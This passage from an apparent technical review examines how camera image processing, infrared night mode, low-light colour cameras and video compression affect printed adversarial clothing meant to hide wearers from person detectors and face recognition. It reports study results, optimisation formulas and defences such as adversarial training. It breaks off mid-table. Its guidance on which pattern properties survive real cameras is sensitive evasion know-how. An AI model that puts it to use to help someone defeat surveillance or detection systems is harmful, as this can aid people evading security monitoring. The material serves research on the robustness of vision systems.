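The table shows how two cameras with identical sensors process an orange area and a grey area of the same shirt, using invented numbers. Camera A has balanced white correctly and uses the matrix above with $\gamma=2.2$. Camera B has a brick wall in view, applies half of the matrix's correction and uses $\gamma=1.8$. Each entry lists the red, green and blue values.

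| After | Orange, camera A | Orange, camera B | Grey, camera A | Grey, camera B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing | 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 |
| White balance | 0.60, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.48, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.24, 0.30, 0.40 |
| Colour matrix | 0.81, 0.24, 0.08 | 0.54, 0.28, 0.18 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.21, 0.30, 0.43 |
| Tone curve (0–255) | 232, 133, 79 | 182, 126, 97 | 148, 148, 148 | 108, 130, 159 |

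Camera A delivers a vivid orange next to a neutral grey, and camera B a dull brown next to a steel blue. Thys and colleagues randomly varied brightness and contrast during optimisation. Lower contrast would turn the orange into something close to the brown, but no change in brightness or contrast turns grey into blue. Yuan and Zhang, describing common practice in 2026, still list brightness as the only colour change among the usual transformations. A pattern optimised with only these colour changes has not been trained on the colours that camera B delivers.

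The camera preserves differences in brightness between the pattern's areas much better than their hue. This favours patterns with strong contrast between light and dark, especially in infrared night mode, when hue disappears altogether. Yan and colleagues penalise patterns during optimisation if their average brightness strays from the middle of the range or their variation falls too low. This leaves room for a camera to brighten or darken the print before its colours clip, although it does not model any ISP.

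### Denoising and sharpening

Most denoising methods average a pixel with others that resemble it. The bilateral filter uses neighbours of similar brightness, and non-local means uses pixels with similar surroundings, even distant ones. Both keep strong edges and smooth away faint differences. Cameras usually smooth more as they raise the gain in low light, so similar colours in a print that are distinct at noon can merge at dusk. Non-local means should preserve a repeating print better than a single panel, because it can average each motif with its copies.

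Sharpening adds back the difference between a pixel and the average around it:

$$y=x+k\,(x-\bar{x})$$

Suppose an edge separates areas of brightness 100 and 140, and the camera sharpens it with $k=1$ and an average over three pixels. The pixels on either side of the edge become 87 and 153, so the step is 67 instead of the 40 recorded without sharpening. If the software then averages every three pixels into one, the step falls to 49 before the image reaches the detector. A detector that receives full-size tiles gets the sharpened print with hard outlines that the pattern's designer may never have simulated.

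### Perturbations tied to one pipeline

The clearest evidence that a camera's image signal processor (ISP) can determine whether an attack works comes from *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021). They photographed images on a monitor and used software to add faint perturbations to the RAW files. Each perturbation was meant to make a classifier mislabel the picture after processing by one particular ISP. They used two hardware ISPs, the ARM Mali C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, and two software ones, one that only demosaiced and one that also applied a bilateral filter. They used the same classifier throughout, fine-tuned on ISP output.

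Perturbations succeeded on their own ISP in 93.5% to 98.2% of cases. On the other ISPs they mostly succeeded in 15% to 40%.

Perturbations computed for the ISP with the bilateral filter worked on the plain demosaicing ISP 94.3% of the time, but those computed for plain demosaicing worked on the filtering ISP only 40.4% of the time. A perturbation made without the filter may not survive it. By the same reasoning, testing a pattern on a camera that processes images heavily is a better guide to how it will work on a camera that processes them lightly than the reverse.

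Phan and colleagues then optimised the perturbation to fool the classifier through one ISP without changing its answer through the others. The attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on the chosen ISP and transferred to the others less than 5% of the time. A similar attack on one of two lenses, with the ISP held fixed, fooled the classifier 90% of the time through the chosen lens and less than 10% through the other. In this case, the perturbation was shown on a monitor and passed through the optics.

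Zhang, Dong and Heide built a defence on this idea. Their software converts a picture back into an estimated RAW image and then processes it into a colour picture again, which tends to remove patterns that no sensor would have recorded. Against a standard attack that changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 levels, a classifier with this defence labelled 66% of images correctly, compared with 50% for the best rival method and 22% for JPEG compression. The defence worked less well when the software converted the picture only part of the way back to RAW. Against a simpler attack, accuracy was 57% with RAW data, 53% with demosaiced data and 44% with data from after the tone curve.

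An attack designed to get round such defences cut accuracy to 39%. This drop shows that much of the protection depends on the attacker ignoring the processing, though 39% is still far better than the best rival defence's 6%.

Adversarial clothing is a physical attack, but both studies used digital ones. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022), a survey, counts an attack as physical if it changes the object before the camera records it. Phan and colleagues added their ISP perturbations after the sensor, and those in the defence study were added to finished image files. The perturbations were also faint. A change of 4 levels is small enough for a denoiser to remove, whereas the orange and grey areas in the table differ by 84 levels of red on camera A and 74 on camera B.

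### The same patches on six cameras

Wei and colleagues tested printed patches across cameras by photographing two people together, one carrying a patch and one without. They used a Sony α7R4, a Canon DS126231 and four phones: an iPhone 15, a Redmi K20, a Huawei P50 and a Samsung S22. Each camera took 20 images per patch, five in each of four sessions, for a total of 720 images. The detector was YOLOv5 with 640-pixel input and a confidence threshold of 0.25. A box around only half of the body still counted as a detection.

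| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Thys and colleagues, 2019 | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| T-SEA | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| New method without ISP model | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70% |
| New method with random ISP settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68% |
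| Full new method | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 96% |

The 2019 patch fooled the detector in 7 of 20 Canon images and in none of the 20 from the iPhone. The detector's confidence in people without a patch hardly changed between cameras, so the cameras affected the pattern much more than the person. Camera processing can also make people harder to recognise, however. *CamPro* (2024) describes a camera with ISP settings tuned to defeat face recognition, and a commercial service recognised none of 300 faces in its pictures. An installer's ordinary settings are not tuned for that purpose, but tests still need a plain-clothes control.

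Each cell in the table covers only 20 images, so one image changes the rate by five percentage points, and images from the same session resemble one another. Small differences between cameras are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and even 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a true rate of about 86%. The gap between 0 and 35% is less likely to be due to chance.

Cameras cannot fully explain the older patches' poor results. In digital images with no added ISP processing, the 2019 patch hid only 19.7% of people from this detector, though at a much stricter threshold of 0.001. Wei and colleagues attribute T-SEA's physical failure to its tendency to produce several partial boxes, which count as detections. The version of the new patch that did not account for the ISP still averaged 70%.

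### The learned ISP model and the two-player optimisation

To optimise a pattern against an ISP, the software must calculate how a small change in the print alters the finished picture. Conventional ISPs use hand-written steps that do not allow this calculation. Wei and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate one, using 2,270 examples from an open-source ISP simulator. The network takes an image and six settings, $\Theta$, and returns the processed image. The project page lists the settings as gamma, colour matrix, brightness and contrast, non-local means denoising, spatial filtering, and hue and saturation.

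Two optimisations then take turns. An attacker changes the patch to hide people while the ISP settings stay fixed, and a defender changes the ISP settings to make people visible again while the patch stays fixed. In the symbols used earlier for expectation over transformation, the goal is roughly

$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\;\max_{\Theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_n c_n\big(A(f_{ISP}(p,\Theta),x,t)\big)\Big]$$

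where $f_{ISP}$ is the learned model. Ordinary expectation over transformation would average over $\Theta$ as well. Here the patch has to work under the settings that harm it most.

Wei and colleagues tested versions of their method with parts removed. The mean was 70% without an ISP model, 68% with an ISP model whose settings were drawn at random, and 96% with a search for the worst settings. They rank random settings above no model because the confidence scores in example photographs were steadier, but the counts do not support that ranking. A statement that a published pattern's designers "simulated the camera" is therefore weak evidence by itself, because the way the simulated settings were chosen made a difference of 28 points in this study.

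ISP processing mostly strengthened patterns in the team's own digital test, although the team argues that it inherently weakens them. The team ran nine kinds of patch, including random noise, through four ISP settings, and 35 of the 36 success rates were higher than on unprocessed images. The full method's success rate rose from 54% to between 57% and 74%. The rate for random noise also rose, from 7% to as much as 15%, so part of the increase comes from damage to the picture as a whole. Colour processing can evidently either strengthen or weaken a pattern.

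The simulation applies the ISP model only to the patch, then pastes the result into a finished photograph. A real ISP processes the whole frame, so the wall behind the wearer affects the white balance of the shirt. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model exposure time, aperture or ISO, which at dusk may change how the print looks more than the colour matrix does. The patch was about a fifth of the person's height, or 34 cm for someone 1.7 m tall, which is close to the 40 cm print on the example walker, but the paper does not break down the results by distance.

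### Defences against the camera-agnostic patch

Wei and colleagues tried three defences on the physical images. These are the success rates that remained:

| Defence | Patch without ISP model | Patch with random ISP settings | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 68.3% | 95.8% |
| JPEG compression | 90.8% | 89.2% | 93.3% |
| Finding and removing the patch | 70.0% | 68.3% | 95.8% |
| Detector retrained on patch without ISP model | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
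| Detector retrained on patch with random ISP settings | 5.8% | 0.0% | 10.8% |
| Detector retrained on full method's patch | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

JPEG compression lowered the full method's rate by three images out of 120 and raised the other two rates by about 21 points, so further loss of image quality does not always help the detector. The removal software, which looks for patches and blanks them out, changed none of the rates, presumably because it did not detect the printed patches in real photographs.

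Adversarial training, which retrains the detector on pictures that contain patches, with the people in them correctly marked, worked far better. The patches' success rate fell to between 0% and 10.8%, while average precision on ordinary pictures dropped from 85.0% to 84.0% at worst. In the digital test, the retrained detectors scored 92% to 96% on pictures with patches, well above their results on pictures without them, probably because they had learned to treat the pattern as a sign of a person.

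The three patches come from one family, so testing each against detectors retrained on the others is a mild test. The table does not include a pattern newly optimised against a retrained detector, which a determined attacker would use. Still, the result means that a camera owner can make a published pattern useless by updating the detector, without changing the camera.

### Surveillance cameras and neural image processing

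The camera's image signal processor (ISP) weakens adversarial patterns designed without accounting for it, but not consistently. It has much less effect on a pattern optimised against the worst ISP settings.

None of the six devices was a surveillance camera. A preprint on the same framework, *Challenging AI+Camera Systems with Physical Adversarial Attacks*, also reports two cameras and four smartphones. Phones and system cameras have larger budgets for optics and processing than most surveillance cameras, and their makers tune them for pleasing photographs. A surveillance ISP may smooth images more heavily and continuously adjust white balance as the light changes over hours.

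Later work has adopted ISP modelling faster than testing under surveillance conditions. *ISPCloak* (2026) names ProjAttacker, a method for projected patterns, as another that simulates the ISP during optimisation. Yet Zhu and colleagues filmed the visible-light half of their 2026 clothing tests with an iPhone 13 Pro. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) uses surveillance settings, with wearers in a room, a lift, a shopping centre and a street. The detector misses them in the examples shown, but a success rate cannot be inferred from these illustrations.

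The Hikvision trial by Huang and colleagues remains the best evidence from real surveillance hardware. It shows that a large pattern can survive at least one surveillance ISP. Because no other camera filmed the same walks, the trial cannot show how much that ISP weakened the pattern, or whether a smaller print would have survived.

Some newer cameras replace part of the conventional ISP with a neural network, mainly to clean up dark pictures. There seems to be no published test of printed clothing on such a camera. The closest evidence comes from the RAW-based defence, which rebuilds the colour picture with both a neural ISP and a conventional one and blends the results. Against one attack, accuracy was 65.4% with the neural ISP alone and 64.3% with the conventional one alone, so the neural version was hardly better at removing faint perturbations. Both worked from a RAW image that another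 neural network had already estimated, and that step may account for most of the protection. A neural denoiser in a camera could behave differently with a bold print in the dark, because where the signal is weak it fills in detail based on its training data, which may contain nothing like an adversarial pattern.

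## Infrared night mode

When longer exposures and higher gain no longer give a usable colour picture, most surveillance cameras switch to a black-and-white, near-infrared night mode. This can erase a printed pattern from the image while leaving the wearer clearly visible.

### The switch from colour to grey

The silicon sensor in an ordinary camera responds to light from roughly 350 to 1100 nm, according to *Incorporating Near-Infrared Information into Semantic Image Segmentation* (2014), whereas people see almost nothing beyond 700 nm. By day, a filter in front of the sensor keeps out the infrared part, which would distort the colours. Axis' *IR in surveillance* (2026) describes what changes at nightfall:

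1. The light in the scene falls below a certain level.
2. The camera slides the infrared-blocking filter aside, so that near-infrared light reaches the sensor together with whatever visible light remains.
3. Infrared lamps, either built into the camera or mounted separately, light the scene, usually at 850 nm.
4. The camera delivers a grey picture.

The light level that triggers the switch to night mode is adjustable, as an Axis camera manual explains, so two identical cameras on the same street can be in different modes at the same time. Some infrared lamps emit light at 940 nm, which makes their faint red glow less likely to be seen, but sensors are slightly less sensitive at that wavelength.

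Switching to infrared often helps the detector. Because the camera's own lamps light the scene, it no longer needs the longest shutter times and the highest gain. Axis considers infrared-lit pictures particularly suitable for video analytics because they have strong contrast and low noise. They can be less sharp, because ordinary lenses focus infrared and visible light at slightly different distances. Lenses corrected for infrared avoid this.

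Built-in lamps also light nearby people far more strongly than distant ones. If a lamp spreads its light evenly over the view, the light on a surface falls with the square of the distance. When the walker is 3 m from the example camera along the ground, the walker's chest is 4.0 m from the camera. At 20 m along the ground, the chest is 20.2 m away, so it receives 25 times as much light at the nearer point. With exposure set for the far point, the shirt would be pure white at the near one. Some cameras dim their lamps or adjust the beam to prevent this.

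### Why different colours become the same grey

Under lamps that emit only around 850 nm, the integral for a sensor cell's reading shrinks to a product of the lamplight, the cloth's reflectance and the cell's sensitivity at that one wavelength:

$$v_k\approx E_{850}\,R_{850}\,Q_{k,850}$$

The picture loses its hue because the sensitivity $Q_{k,850}$ is nearly the same for the red, green and blue cells. Their filters were made to separate visible colours, but all let near-infrared light through. Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) show this overlap for three different colour cameras in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*.

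Infrared night mode removes a print's hues, and it also merges the light and dark areas because most dyed fabrics have a similar reflectance $R_{850}$. Niu and colleagues photographed the same clothes through three filters: one that blocked infrared, one that passed only wavelengths above 700 nm, and one that passed a 40 nm band around 850 nm. The prints faded above 700 nm and faded further in the narrow band. The team also measured reflectance across wavelengths at 50 points in each of two scenes. The curves differed widely in visible light and nearly coincided around 850 nm.

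A larger survey of clothing supports this. Ono (2025), in *A Color-Based Multispectral Imaging Approach for a Human Detection Camera*, photographed 85 cotton, polyester and wool garments and fabrics in many colours in daylight. Ono used a camera that records each narrow band of wavelengths separately and analysed the bands from 400 to 900 nm. The dyes absorbed different parts of the visible spectrum, but nearly all the samples reflected strongly in near-infrared. Some blue and green garments were still dark at 708 nm and became much brighter at slightly longer wavelengths.

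A print that is black and white by day can appear an even pale grey at night, because its visibility in infrared mode depends on its contrast at 850 nm. Strong visible contrast helps a pattern survive daytime colour processing but does not guarantee that it will survive at night.

Not all clothing becomes brighter in near-infrared. Ono found that undyed wool and grey cotton did not, and that leather and synthetic leather reflected little of it. *Identification of Textile Fibres Using a Near Infra-Red (NIR) Camera* (Eghtedari, Pecyna and colleagues, 2025) describes carbon black, a dye that absorbs from 400 to 1700 nm and so stays black. Military fabrics have to match vegetation in near-infrared, and *Smart Textiles for Visible and IR Camouflage Application* gives typical reflectances from under 10% for black to about 60% for khaki.

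A garment's appearance by day does not reliably predict how it will look in infrared night mode. Denny (2015), in *Recognising changes in visual representation of clothing in CCTV imaging*, filmed four dark garments with one surveillance camera in both day and night modes, and the tone of each changed noticeably. Axis gives the example of a dark jacket that appears much lighter at night.

### Street lighting in a grey picture

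A grey picture does not prove that only infrared light formed it. In night mode the sensor still collects visible light, so a print under a street lamp may keep some of its daytime contrast. Suppose that a fraction $s$ of the signal from a white surface comes from visible light and the rest from the infrared lamps. A piece of cloth that reflects $V$ of the visible light and $I$ of the infrared then has the brightness

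$$Y=s\,V+(1-s)\,I$$

The table shows the contrast between a dark area with $V=0.10$ and $I=0.60$ and a light area with $V=0.50$ and $I=0.65$, calculated as the difference between their brightnesses divided by the sum. The reflectances are invented but follow the pattern that Ono measured.

| Share of visible light | Dark area | Light area | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
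| 50% | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.04 |

Even when street lighting provides half of the signal, the print keeps only about a third of its contrast. Some cameras add a filter that blocks visible light in night mode, mainly to suppress headlight glare. For those cameras, the last row applies regardless of the street lighting.

A detector can still find the person despite the fading, because the outline, head and limbs remain visible. Niu and colleagues ran the standard version of YOLOv5s, a small detector trained on ordinary colour photographs, on infrared images of people in ordinary clothes. It found 98% of them at distances of 3 to 5 m. Its average confidence fell from 0.89 at 3 m to 0.72 at 5 m, so it may be much closer to the detection threshold farther away.

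### A pattern designed for night mode

Niu and colleagues also designed a near-infrared pattern that uses brightness contrast instead of colour. They dressed digital human figures in clothing with light and dark areas, placed them in front of real infrared backgrounds photographed at night, and searched for the arrangement that gave the lowest detection scores. The search required only the detector's output.

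They tested the result on two versions of the detector. One was the standard YOLOv5s. The other was the same model after further training on 13,000 infrared video frames. These are the attack success rates in simulation:

| Figure | Standard detector | Detector retrained on infrared |
|---|---|---|
| All dark | 0.7% | 75.9% |
| All white except the head | 23.2% | 58.4% |
| Random light and dark areas | 12.9% | 79.8% |
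| Computed pattern | 56.2% | 94.1% |

Retraining on infrared images made the detector easier to fool in every row. Niu and colleagues think this happened because people in infrared footage mostly appear in plain, pale clothes, so a model trained on them performs poorly on anything else. Another possible explanation is that the 13,000 training frames showed only 13 people. The retrained detector missed three out of four plain dark figures, so it had probably learned what those 13 people looked like. A larger and more varied training set might have given the opposite result. The standard detector missed hardly any of the dark figures, which suggests that it can find a person by the outline alone.

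In the physical trials, volunteers wore the computed pattern, an all-white control or ordinary clothes. Niu and colleagues photographed them from all sides and in motion, at three distances. Some pictures included all three kinds of clothing, so each had the same exposure and lighting. They used the standard detector.

| Distance | Ordinary clothes, detected | All-white control, success rate | Computed pattern, success rate |
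|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 100% | 33% | 76% |
| 4 m | 99% | 34% | 91% |
| 5 m | 96% | 28% | 96% |
| Average | 98% | 32% | 88% |

The white control, which was very bright but had no computed arrangement, hid the wearer in about a third of cases, perhaps partly because a camera on automatic exposure darkens the rest of the picture when something bright enters it. The arrangement accounts for the remaining 56 percentage points.

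The pattern worked better at 5 m than at 3 m. Niu and colleagues explain that at close range the camera no longer recorded the pattern's dark areas as black, and the head, hands and feet became more visible. They infer that the pattern suits the longer distances typical of surveillance, but the trials stopped at 5 m. If the distances were measured from the lens, the same distances from the example camera would put a walker 1.3 to 4.2 m away along the ground, and the line of sight to the chest would slope down at 33 to 64 degrees.

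The physical success rate of 88% is also well above the 56% measured in simulation with the same detector, although physical results are usually worse than simulated ones. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the simulated views and the photographs cover different ranges of position and a real camera's exposure reacts to the pattern. The garment covered most of the body, so its results are a poor guide to how a 40 cm print would perform, and the physical trials used only one small detector.

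Night mode therefore defeats patterns that depend on colour, but it does not make person detection secure. Niu and colleagues suggest retraining the detector on images that contain patterns that still work in infrared. They also suggest moving the lamps away from the lens, because much of the pattern's contrast depends on the two being close together. Separate lamps take up more space and cast shadows that the camera can record. Sites that already use standalone infrared lamps would need their own test, since the published success rates assume lamps around the lens.

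### Face recognition under infrared lamps

Face recognition in near-infrared has a similar weakness. It had seemed harder to attack than recognition in colour, because infrared pictures vary less with the lighting and have one channel instead of three, which leaves an attacker fewer values to change. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif tested this assumption with printed spectacle frames.

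The systems they attacked store one ordinary colour photograph of each enrolled person. A neural network $f$ turns every picture into a list of numbers, and the system compares the list for a new infrared picture with each stored list, using the cosine of the angle between them as a measure of similarity. The person with the most similar list is the answer. To make the system name anyone but the wearer, Cohen and Sharif looked for the change $\delta$ to the frames that maximises

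$$L=-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,G_{w}\big)+\max_{c\neq w}\,\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,G_{c}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the infrared picture of the wearer $w$, and $G_c$ is the stored list for person $c$. Increasing $L$ makes the face less similar to the wearer's own photograph and more similar to the closest other person's. For impersonation, the optimisation instead raises the similarity to one chosen person and lowers it for everyone else who comes close. Both optimisations average over small shifts of the frames and several pictures of the wearer, as expectation over transformation does for clothing.

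Cohen and Sharif photographed three people wearing the printed frames in a dark room, with infrared lamps around the camera, and took ten pictures for each attack. Across six models, the system identified the wearer as the wrong person in 98% of pictures and as the chosen person in 78%. One model, which had undergone adversarial training with rectangular patches, still identified the wrong person in 97% of pictures, but impersonation succeeded in only 37%, and nearly all of those successes came from one wearer. With only three wearers, testing one more person could change these rates considerably.

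An attacker who does not know the model does much worse. When printed frames computed for one model were photographed and tested on a related model, it gave the wrong name for 23% to 63% of pictures. Between models of different design, the rate was mostly below 15%. In simulation, frames transferred between related models 69% to 100% of the time, so printing and photographing them made transfer much less reliable.

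The physical tests used faces close to the camera, centred and seen from the front, as at a door terminal. On the example camera, a face 16 cm wide spans only about 31 pixels at 5 m, and a spectacle frame covers just a few of those. The frames were also printed in greys on a laser printer. When Cohen and Sharif printed a full grey scale and photographed it in near-infrared, its brightness still ranged from 40 to 180 out of 255. Most dyed cloth would lose more of its contrast, so the success of these frames is weak evidence that a printed shirt would work.

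### Near-infrared and thermal infrared

Much of the research on "infrared" clothing concerns thermal cameras, which differ from an ordinary camera in night mode in almost every respect:

| | Near-infrared night mode | Thermal infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | mostly 0.7 to 1.1 µm, lamps at 0.85 µm | 8 to 14 µm |
| Sensor | the same silicon sensor as by day | a separate thermal sensor |
| Source of the radiation | lamps, the moon, street lighting | the warm body itself |
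| What makes cloth bright | high reflectance | high surface temperature |
| Window glass | lets the radiation through | blocks it |
| Typical use | recognising people | detecting presence, up to kilometres away |

A shirt at 30 °C radiates at around 10 µm and emits practically nothing at 0.85 µm, so a pattern of warm and cool areas that is bold on a thermal camera does not appear in a night-mode picture. Conversely, a pattern that appears in night mode can be invisible to a thermal camera, because dyes that differ at 0.85 µm can have the same temperature.

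*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, a paper at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, presents a black T-shirt with heating pads. When the pads warm the cloth to about 30 °C, the black dye turns transparent and uncovers a colour pattern, while the heat forms a second pattern for the thermal camera. The stated success rate is above 80% in "diverse real-world surveillance environments". The abstract calls the two kinds of camera visible and infrared, which can mislead because "infrared" here refers to thermal imaging, not infrared night mode.

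The infrared detectors in that work are thermal. In its digital tests, the heat pattern hid 80% to 89% of people in one set of thermal images, while the colour pattern hid only 38% to 54% of people in the INRIA photographs. In the physical example pictures, the T-shirt worked at viewing angles within 35 degrees, and both detectors missed the wearer at distances up to 30 m. Beyond 30 m, the colour pattern became too small and blurred to work, but the heat pattern still worked.

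None of these figures applies to an ordinary camera at night. In night mode, the heat pattern would be invisible and the colour pattern would probably fade like any other dyed print. The daytime result can't be used instead, because it depends on colours that the night-mode picture lacks.

The same caution applies to the clothes that Zhu and colleagues made from 25 mm squares. The team filmed wearers from every side at 2 to 15 m, using a phone for visible images and a FLIR T560 camera for thermal images. Phones normally have a fixed infrared-blocking filter, so neither device recorded what a surveillance camera records at 850 nm. If a claim about infrared clothing mentions temperature, insulation or FLIR cameras, it usually refers to a thermal test, while 850 nm lamps or a removable filter usually indicate night mode.

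### Cameras that keep colour at night

Infrared night mode hinders colour patterns only while it is on, and manufacturers increasingly sell cameras that avoid it by using wider lens openings, more sensitive sensors and white lamps.

A wider lens opening lets in more light, and an F1.0 lens passes four times as much as an F2.0 lens. Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer, combines an F1.0 lens with a large 1/1.2-inch format sensor and advertises vivid colour down to 0.0005 lux, the light of a moonless, starlit night.

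How much of a print would survive in such a picture depends on the number of photons per pixel. A lens with f-number $N$ delivers the illuminance $E R/(4N^2)$ to the sensor, where $E$ is the light on the scene in lux and $R$ the share that the cloth reflects. One lux of white light carries roughly $10^{16}$ photons per square metre per second. A pixel of area $A$ therefore receives, during an exposure of $t$ seconds,

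$$n\approx10^{16}\,\frac{E\,R\,A\,t}{4N^2}$$

photons. If the example camera had an F1.0 lens and a 1/1.2-inch sensor, its pixels would be about 5.8 µm wide. For cloth that reflects half the light and a shutter time of 1/25 s, the numbers are:

| Light on the scene | Photons per pixel | Signal-to-noise ratio, $\sqrt{n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 lux, a candle 1 m away | 1,700 | 41 |
| 0.1 lux, a full moon | 170 | 13 |
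| 0.0005 lux, starlight | 0.8 | 0.9 |

These are upper limits, because colour filters and the sensor lose some of the photons, and the dark parts of a print reflect fewer. At 1 lux, a coarse colour pattern should remain clear. At 0.0005 lux, a frame contains less than one photon per pixel, so a usable picture requires a longer exposure or averaging over many frames or pixels. This works for a still car park, but at a shutter time of 1/3 s a walker's print smears over 47 cm, more than its width.

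Axis tested two of its low-light cameras on mannequins and coloured objects in a studio, at a distance of 2 to 3 m. Axis' *Lightfinder* (2026) reports these results:

| Light on the scene | Newer camera, F1.1 | Older camera, F1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.6 lux | clear colours, bright picture | discernible colours, some grain |
| 0.11 to 0.17 lux | muted colours, background still visible | shadowy and grainy, foreground discernible |

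The comparison uses still scenes, but Axis says low-light cameras are best judged with movement in view. It also warns against comparing different manufacturers' quoted minimum light levels, because no common standard defines how to measure them or what counts as an acceptable picture. A lux figure in a datasheet therefore does not show whether a camera can still record the colours of a moving shirt.

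In scenes without any light, some Hikvision cameras switch on a white lamp and keep filming in colour. Within the lamp's range, the shutter can stay short and the dyes again reflect distinct colours, so a pattern that night mode would have erased may work. The colours still will not match those in a daytime test, because the lamp's light has a different spectrum from daylight and weakens with distance.

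Other cameras, described in a Hikvision release carried by the news agency AAP, switch automatically from infrared to white light at night and offer three lighting options. A single night's recording from such a camera may contain both grey and coloured footage, and one success rate cannot describe both. Another release carried by AAP describes a move towards cameras with two sensors. These typically take brightness from an infrared picture and colour from a visible one, so a print could reappear as a tint on evenly bright cloth, which differs from both a daytime picture and an ordinary night-mode one.

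The closest published evidence on printed clothing in low light remains the Hikvision trial by Huang and colleagues. If that camera was still recording in colour in poor light, the trial suggests that a large pattern can still work in a dim colour image, but provides no evidence about grey images.

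## Video compression and where the detector runs

The example camera produces 622 megabits a second at 25 frames a second and 12 bits per pixel, the format most encoders take. Few networks or recorders can handle that from every camera on a site, so an encoder in the camera compresses the video before sending it. If the operator caps the stream at 4 megabits a second, less than 1% of the original data remains. Compression can remove detail from an adversarial pattern, but this matters only if the detector works on the compressed video, which a detector inside the camera usually does not.

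### From picture to bitstream

H.264, the codec that much of the surveillance industry uses, and its successor H.265 follow the same steps:

1. Colour conversion: the encoder turns each pixel's red, green and blue values into one luma value and two chroma values. In high-definition video, luma is $Y=0.2126R+0.7152G+0.0722B$, and the chroma values $C_b$ and $C_r$ are scaled versions of $B-Y$ and $R-Y$.
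2. Subsampling: it keeps luma for every pixel but only one pair of chroma values for each square of 2 by 2 pixels. Engineers call this scheme 4:2:0.
3. Prediction: it divides the frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels in H.264, or up to 64 by 64 in H.265. It predicts each block from neighbouring blocks in the same frame, or from a block of another frame that it shifts to follow the movement.
4. Transform: it subtracts the prediction from the real block and expresses the remainder as a set of coefficients, one for each stripe frequency and direction. H.264 transforms squares of 4 or 8 pixels, and H.265 squares of up to 32.
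5. Quantisation: it divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number.
6. Packing: it writes the whole numbers and the movement information into a compact bitstream.

The decoder reverses these steps, and a filter smooths the joins between blocks. AV1, a newer codec that some cameras offer, works similarly. Nearly all the loss happens in subsampling and quantisation. Prediction itself loses nothing, because the remainder corrects its errors, but those errors stay in the picture wherever the remainder rounds to zero.

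### Colour at half resolution

At 10 m the example camera records 96 pixels per metre for brightness (luma) but only 48 samples per metre for colour (chroma). The finest stripes it can record therefore repeat every 2.1 cm in luma and every 4.2 cm in chroma. A print whose stripes repeat more often than every 4.2 cm keeps them only if its colours differ in brightness.

Red (220, 60, 60) and green (60, 110, 36) look very different, but both have a luma of 94, so only chroma separates them in the video. If a print has stripes of these colours that are one pixel wide in the frame, each chroma sample averages a red pixel with a green one, and the decoder returns a uniform brown (140, 85, 48). The same stripes in dark grey (30) and light grey (200) stay distinct because luma has a value for every pixel.

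Wider stripes lose less colour contrast. Averaging two neighbouring pixels leaves smooth stripes with $\cos(\pi s/p)$ of their contrast, where $s$ is the width of cloth that one pixel covers and $p$ is the length of the repeat. At 10 m, stripes with a 4.2 cm repeat keep 71% of their contrast, and stripes with a 10 cm repeat keep 95%.

If the software shrinks the whole frame to 640 pixels wide, the detector can't receive repeats shorter than 6.25 cm, so half-resolution colour removes little more of the pattern. Many cameras also send a second, smaller stream, and an operator may run the detector on that stream to save computing power. In a stream of 640 by 360 pixels, the chroma is 320 by 180, and the shortest red-green repeat at 10 m is 12.5 cm, so a 40 cm print has room for three repeats. In infrared night mode the picture is grey, so the lower colour resolution has no effect.

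### The quantisation step

The encoder controls the loss with a quantisation setting, QP, which runs from 0 to 51 in ordinary H.264 video. The step size is about

$$\Delta\approx2^{(QP-4)/6}$$

so it doubles with every 6 points, from 16 at QP 28 to 32 at QP 34. At QP 28, a coefficient of 42 becomes $42/16\approx2.6$, which rounds to 3, and the decoder restores 48. A coefficient of 12 comes back as 16. At QP 34 they come back as 32 and 0, so the second has vanished. Above QP 29, H.264 uses a smaller step for chroma than for luma (25 instead of 32 at QP 34), which slightly favours colour.

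How much contrast a print needs to survive follows from the size of its coefficients. Smooth stripes that vary by $A$ levels above and below their average, and match one of the transform's frequencies, give a coefficient of about

$$c=\frac{N\,A}{\sqrt2}$$

in a block $N$ pixels wide. For the two greys, $A$ is 85 and $N$ is 8, so $c$ is about 480. Rounding at QP 34 shifts that by at most 16, or 3%. Compression at ordinary settings therefore barely changes a bold, coarse print.

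O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022) measured how compression affects the detector itself in *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*. They compressed 50 surveillance videos with x264, an open-source H.264 encoder, and ran a YOLOv5 detector on 5,790 labelled frames. They set the compression with the constant rate factor (CRF), which holds quality roughly steady and lets the bitrate vary. A higher CRF means more compression. Their accuracy measure, F1, combines the share of objects found with the share of boxes that are correct. The last two columns below are calculated from the formulas above, assuming transform blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and a QP equal to the CRF, which is only roughly true.

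| CRF | Average bitrate | F1 | Step size | Smallest light-dark difference that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
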